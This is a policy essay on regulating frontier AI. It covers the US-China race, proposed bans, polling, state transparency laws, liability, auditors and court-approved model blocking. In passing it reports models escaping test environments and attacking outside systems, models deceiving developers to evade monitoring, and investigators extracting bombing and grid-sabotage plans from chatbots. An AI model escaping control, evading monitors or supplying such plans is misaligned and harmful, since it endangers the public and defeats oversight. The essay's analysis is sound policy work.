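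Anthropic argues that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. It estimates that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by at least several months, and that tighter controls on chips and on copying models could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. It expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead makes safety easier, because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip tests. It cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

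These figures are a problem for Amodei's September plan, in which he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is several months, they can't take the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk unless they first extend their lead or reach an agreement with Beijing. Coxon wants such an agreement and hopes Chinese researchers who see the same dangers will favour "mutual slowing".

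Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A country can lead in chatbots and lag in factories, energy or drones, and a small lead may disappear with the next release. Bauschard also finds it contradictory that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet assumes Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. The contradiction isn't complete, because Amodei says Chinese projects would risk losing control too. But it does weaken the case for racing, because it matters much less which country built the winning system if nobody can control it.

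Bauschard also worries that the race could cause a war. If Beijing believed an American company was about to gain a permanent advantage, it might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI first. The large lead that Anthropic regards as a safety margin could make this more likely.

*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, identifies a different inconsistency. People sometimes say that only America can produce frontier models, and also that China would overtake it if America slowed. Both could be true if Chinese companies can catch up by copying but struggle to go further, in which case an American slowdown would slow China as well. Nobody has tested this. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, but their estimate doesn't cover how fast it would progress afterwards.

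American officials have used the China argument in different ways. In May, when the two governments were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested in talking because America was ahead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once a government treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can call any slowdown dangerous.

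The administration hasn't applied the argument consistently, since it allowed sales of some AI chips to China in January. Supporters, including Sacks, say the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Amodei says filling Chinese data centres with American chips threatens American leadership more than any state law does. Anthropic has an interest here too, because the controls it wants would hold back its Chinese competitors. But it has also given up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, so its position isn't purely self-serving.

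Staying ahead of China through export controls requires tracking chips and checking customers, the same powers that libertarians distrust in a safety law.

### The case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to outlaw superintelligence. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti goes much further than Amodei, who would slow the development of powerful AI but might still build it.

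*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, would ban building superintelligence for 20 years to give countries time to create institutions that could manage it. Developers of powerful models would need licences, and nobody could use AI to improve AI without limit. Patients would lose little that they already have, because people could keep using today's tools, but the plan would delay any discoveries that require far more capable systems.

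Even if only people alive today count, a 20-year wait can make sense. With the real death rate, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of almost exactly 20 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. If research removes a fifth each year, the best wait is under 13 years. A fixed 20-year period would then lead to more deaths for little extra safety, unless governments were willing to end it early.

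The objection about state power applies more strongly to the ban, because officials would have to keep enforcing it for 20 years while training got cheaper. Miotti accepts this on the grounds that a warning shot might come too late. How convincing that is depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

### What the polls ask

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults from October 2026, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

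People can answer "too fast" for different reasons. Superville and Tang describe voters of both parties who are worried about farmland, water and electricity bills. Someone who doesn't want a data centre next door and someone who expects AI to cause human extinction would both give that answer, but they might want very different laws.

People are less sure who should slow AI down. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Just over a fifth (21 per cent) chose too far, while 58 per cent chose not far enough. Yet 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. This is mostly doubt about the government's competence, and people who hold it don't necessarily fear tyranny.

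Trust also depends on who is in office. In a 2025 Pew survey, with Trump back in the White House, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Dwarkesh Patel warns that the other side will eventually inherit safety laws, but these answers suggest that many people judge a power by who holds it now.

Gallup came closest to asking about the tradeoff in a survey of 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025. Eighty per cent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent chose developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, got a similar result when it polled 2,000 adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or wanted nobody to develop it at all.

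No respondent in these polls was asked about all three quantities. Gallup mentioned slower development but not what people might lose as a result, and neither Gallup nor the institute asked about inspectors, chip tracking or an official who could block a model. Support could fall a good deal if the question mentioned a cancer treatment that arrived five years late. It might also fall if respondents were asked to imagine the politician they trust least in charge of the rules.

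## Can AI be regulated without giving the state these powers?

Many Americans want safety rules for AI but doubt that their government would regulate it well. Several regulatory designs might suit them. The designs can be compared by how much power they give officials, how much they slow AI, and which dangers they leave unaddressed.

### Transparency laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model, and those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model.

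New York's RAISE Act was stronger when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It required yearly independent audits and banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments in March 2026 removed the audit requirement, the ban and a section protecting whistleblowers, and copied much of SB 53 instead.

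New York still goes further in places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer can't run a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, also has broad power to write new rules, which California's agency lacks. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration opened in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later.

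Neither law slows AI much. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law still helps, because a company in a hurry can no longer quietly drop those practices. But a law like this can't make companies much more careful than they already choose to be. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

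Both laws also have a gap in what developers must report. They count a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. When an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and hacked a start-up, nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had to report a case like that only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Regulators need to know about escapes that do little damage, because the next one might do more.

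SB 53's supporters meant it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, so that the state can use what it learns to write better rules later. The report adds that further regulation should follow the law.

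A libertarian might find that alarming, and California soon moved to go further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the tougher SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The resulting recommendations came out in November, less than fourteen months after he signed SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, order the shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Hochul has said New York could require a "kill switch" too, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov.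 Hochul announces*.

These are still only proposals, but they go much further than asking companies to publish reports. Newsom's office justified them by citing dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Those cases would have created pressure for tougher rules even without SB 53. The history therefore shows that passing a light law doesn't prevent proposals for heavier ones, but it is weak evidence that SB 53 led to these proposals.

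### Liability and insurance

A liability rule lets companies release what they like but makes them pay for the harm it causes. A bill in Congress from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, with steeper penalties for wilful violations, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). New York's RAISE Act doesn't let victims sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, though they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

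Liability does very well at limiting state power. Judges and juries decide cases, usually after the harm has happened, so a president can't use liability to hold back a model that criticises tariffs. Companies also don't have to wait for approval, although a nervous company might delay a release on its lawyers' advice.

The weakness is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic that killed 10 million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the damages would come to $100 trillion. Even if the families took the whole company, they would recover 1.5 per cent of that, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to sue. A company that cared only about its shareholders would therefore have far too little reason to prevent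 such catastrophes.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested getting round this by charging companies extra for near misses. Suppose an AI causes $10 million of damage in an accident that had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming the $100 trillion pandemic. A court could add $10 billion in punitive damages, which a large company can pay. But a jury would have to estimate that probability with almost no evidence. If it chose one in 1,000 instead, the punitive damages would be $100 billion. This gives jurors the kind of discretion that Dwarkesh Patel fears in officials, though no single politician appoints all the jurors.

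Compulsory insurance would add a private inspector, the insurer, with its own money at stake. American nuclear plants have worked this way since 1957. The owner of each reactor buys about $500 million of cover, and the whole industry shares larger losses up to roughly $16 billion, where Congress capped the owners' liability. An insurer can refuse cover, which is much like refusing a licence, except that the company can try another insurer but can't try another government. However, an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it covers. It also needs past claims to set a price, and these are plentiful for data breaches but don't exist for AI-designed pandemics.

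### Who chooses the evaluator?

Outside experts could find dangers before anyone gets hurt. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Illinois went further in July and required the largest frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California is moving slowly, and its register doesn't have to be fully running until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

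Winter and Bullock point out that the best-known plans for private regulation still need a skilled government office to license or supervise the private regulators. Libertarians might prefer private evaluators to government inspectors, and using them would make politicians' influence over AI companies less direct, but it wouldn't remove that influence. An official who had no direct power over a model might instead threaten the licence of the firm that approved it.

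Removing the licence creates a different problem, because companies could then choose lenient evaluators. Under a bill that Anthropic drafted, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they check could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Beyer-Jacobs bill would have the government assign the testers, which would stop companies from choosing their own but let officials pick a friendly or hostile one.

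Assigning auditors by lottery would avoid both problems, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it can work. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) arranged for some factories to be assigned auditors at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI models are much harder to measure than pollution, and few organisations can test the best ones. A lottery would therefore have few auditors to draw from, though it would still be better than letting either side choose.

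### Should a judge decide first?

Somebody still has to act on a bad test result. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a much more cautious draft bill that the company had been circulating confidentially in Congress.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the leaked bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm before suspending it. The bill uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override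 state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and RAISE.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. Hashim concluded that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now, although it handled companies' security and escaped models better than the FRONTIER Act does.

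Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse. That position is understandable after the Pentagon's blacklisting and the Fable order. Cimino compared the procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that under the workplace law a court can halt the danger at once, without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison understates the stakes, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should block first and argue later.

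Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, it might fail to limit abuse. An official with a grudge could avoid the demanding court case that an honest official with good evidence would have to go through, and instead send another letter like the one that took Fable off the market. To prevent that, a bill has to restrict the existing powers that are easier to use as well as the new one.

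Congress could compromise by letting Commerce block a model at once but requiring it to win in court within 14 days. When an American judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires after the same period unless the judge extends it. The Fable order lasted 18 days, so under this rule Commerce would have had to defend it to a judge or drop it four days sooner. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders last 45 days, and the developer has to go to court. A shorter limit with the burden of proof on the government would answer much of the libertarian complaint while still letting officials act on the day they discover a danger.

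It is unclear whether Congress will choose anything like this. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, three senior senators were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. One disagreement was over giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

### Expiry dates and narrow definitions

Lawmakers can also make any of these powers expire. The part of the Patriot Act behind the phone-records programme had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it in 2006, 2010 and 2011, when the public didn't know how the National Security Agency was using it. When it came up for renewal again in 2015, after Edward Snowden's leak, Congress ended the bulk collection. The power itself lapsed in 2020. An expiry date therefore seems to work only if voters and legislators can find out how officials have used the power.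 A law that lets officials block AI models should make them publish each order and the reasons for it, with real secrets removed.

Narrow definitions limit officials from the start. Under the Anthropic draft, nobody could plausibly call an opinion about tariffs a biological weapon. But a narrow definition can become outdated as technology changes. Winter and Bullock would let an agency decide which models count as frontier models, because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can. They admit that people have good reason to worry about this. An early version of SB 1047 had a flexible definition, and they think California's legislators probably added a fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups.

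Splitting the job between Congress and an agency might help. Congress could specify in law which harms justify blocking a model, such as mass death, since these will be just as serious in ten years. The agency could update the technical threshold for which models it tests. An ambitious official could then test more models than Congress expected but couldn't add new reasons for banning them.

### Preparing now and regulating later

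Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". They would avoid heavy rules for now and spend a lot on the government's ability to write good ones later. They say governments should hire more AI experts than they currently need, keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies, protect whistleblowers, test models, and help companies guard their weights against theft. Governments could also write some rules in advance that would take effect only after a specified trigger. Most of these steps are easy to reverse, which partly answers Dean Ball's worry about locking in the wrong law.

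The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that if AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing can still be worth paying for. Governments spend far less than this argument would justify. Kornbluh puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Britain's equivalent of the testing centre gets roughly ten times as much as the American one.

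Winter and Bullock's strategy does well on state power and delay. They left out broader emergency powers, partly because of how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Reporting rules, testing staff and whistleblower protection are hard to use against a political enemy. Their main safeguard for everything else is supervision of the agencies by Congress and the White House, which is weaker because much of the pressure on Anthropic came from the White House.

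The harder problem is knowing when to stop preparing and impose heavier rules. Winter and Bullock accept that such rules may be necessary once transformative AI is close. They published their essay in April 2026. By November, the evaluator METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. By Winter and Bullock's reasoning, heavier rules may soon be needed, but the government has built very little of the capacity they wanted in place first.

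### Protecting people instead of restricting AI

In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. Examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, and software that programmers can prove to be free of certain bugs. This would give officials a budget but little new power. Encryption and secure hardware would also make it harder for a government to spy on its citizens, so part of the programme reduces the risks from both the state and AI.

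But defensive technologies such as air filters would not stop a superintelligence. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology, suggested liability rules for people who build and use AI. If those proved too weak, he suggested having a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, which would itself be an enormous power.

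Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and institutions will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and investing in resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents), which they consider the most neglected defence.

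Hospitals provide good evidence for the claim about pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After experiences like that, hospitals are right to adopt AI slowly. If institutions are the main limit on pace, a pause in frontier AI would delay cures by less than accelerationists claim, so the argument weakens the case against a slowdown as well as the case for one.

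But criminals can use a new model as soon as they have an account, while institutions such as hospitals first need trials, training and insurance. Kornbluh cites a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government. Its investigators, posing as attackers, took less than twelve hours to get usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the power grid from each of four leading chatbots. Harm from AI could therefore spread much faster than its benefits. This makes resilience more urgent, but it also makes slow institutions less likely to build the defences in time.

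Another Knight essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, answers a critic who thinks such dangers justify restricting what companies can release. It describes the downsides of those restrictions and proposes ways to build resilience without them, but concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about jobs in 2035. She thinks they ask the wrong question, because AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology. People who share her view can support every proposed resilience project and still want restrictions.

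### Rules for governments

None of the designs so far would stop a government from using AI against its own people, but some laws try to do that directly. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to them being treated badly without justification or in unrelated situations. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of crimes such as kidnapping, or suspects in serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life.

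A judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete what they collected. European legislators therefore thought a judge could rule quickly on an urgent request, which supports a similar procedure for blocking models.

The AI Act has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to military, defence or national security uses, which matter most in Tom Davidson's scenarios of AI-enabled coups. Governments can also test the limits of the Act's bans. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Pride marches. Several legal scholars argued that this broke the Act, but the relevant ban covers only live identification, and a government can claim that its police search the footage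 afterwards.

"Right to compute" laws work in the opposite way. Montana's requires the state to show a compelling reason before it restricts what people do with their own computers, but it doesn't limit how the police use computers. Montana would therefore be a good place to run an open model, but the law wouldn't necessarily protect anyone from surveillance. The Act also adds some regulation, by requiring anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to write a policy for managing the risks. It can't protect Montanans from a federal law, and most proposals for controlling frontier AI are federal or international.

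Winter and Bullock suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI that refuses illegal orders. Officials would test how reliably a model refuses, and agencies couldn't buy one that failed. This would restore some of the protection that free societies now get from soldiers and civil servants who refuse such orders. The tester would have to be independent, because a president planning a coup would be unlikely to fail his own drones. Combined with limits on what officials may do with private conversations, the rule would supply some of what critics found missing from the AI 2040 plan.

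### What light rules leave undone

The table compares the designs on the three tests.

| Design | Power it gives officials | How much it slows AI | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | To demand information and fine companies for silence or lies | Hardly at all | A company that discloses a danger and carries on |
| Liability and insurance | Very little, since courts and insurers decide | A little, through caution | Harms too large for anyone to pay for |
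| Independent evaluators | To license or assign them | Days or weeks per model | Dangers that nobody tests for |
| Court approval before blocking | To ask a judge | Only when a judge agrees | Dangers that move faster than the court |
| Short blocking order, then a court | To stop a model for about two weeks | Briefly, if officials are wrong | Repeated orders against a disliked company |
| Radical optionality | To gather information and prepare | Hardly at all | Whatever happens before the heavier rules arrive |
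| Defence and resilience | To spend money | Not at all | An AI that can defeat the defences |
| Rules for governments | None, since they take power away | Hardly at all | Accidents and private misuse |

The most serious objection to all of these designs is that they may fail against the dangers that led people to ask for heavy rules. Most of them take effect when a model is released or after somebody has been hurt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear that a superintelligence could escape while its developer was still building or testing it. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, but normally only every three months. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents might be six to twelve months away, so a regulator might get two to four of these summaries before then.

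In the earlier example with invented numbers, heavy controls had a net gain of 2 points if tyranny is as bad as extinction. Suppose that a package of light measures cuts the risk of extinction only from 10 per cent to 8, but adds no risk of tyranny and loses 0.1 points through delay. Its net gain is 1.9 points, almost the same. If tyranny is twice as far below a good future as extinction is, the light package is clearly better, because it still gains 1.9 points while the heavy controls lose 1.

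If the light measures cut the risk only to 9.5 per cent, though, their gain falls to 0.4 points. Nobody knows which figure is closer, since no country has tried the whole package. The starting risk matters too. Someone who puts it at 95 per cent and expects the light package to remove a fifth of it would still put the chance of extinction at 76 per cent, and would give little weight to how well the package protects civil liberties.

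Supporters of light rules can reply that if heavier ones are ever needed, they will be safer for having come second, because officials will know more and courts will already have a role. That is a good reason to start with light rules, but it doesn't help if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself. Scher and colleagues want a cap on training for this reason, and no design in the table includes one. Hardware that checks for forbidden training without exposing private data might eventually make a cap less intrusive, but engineers haven't finished building it.
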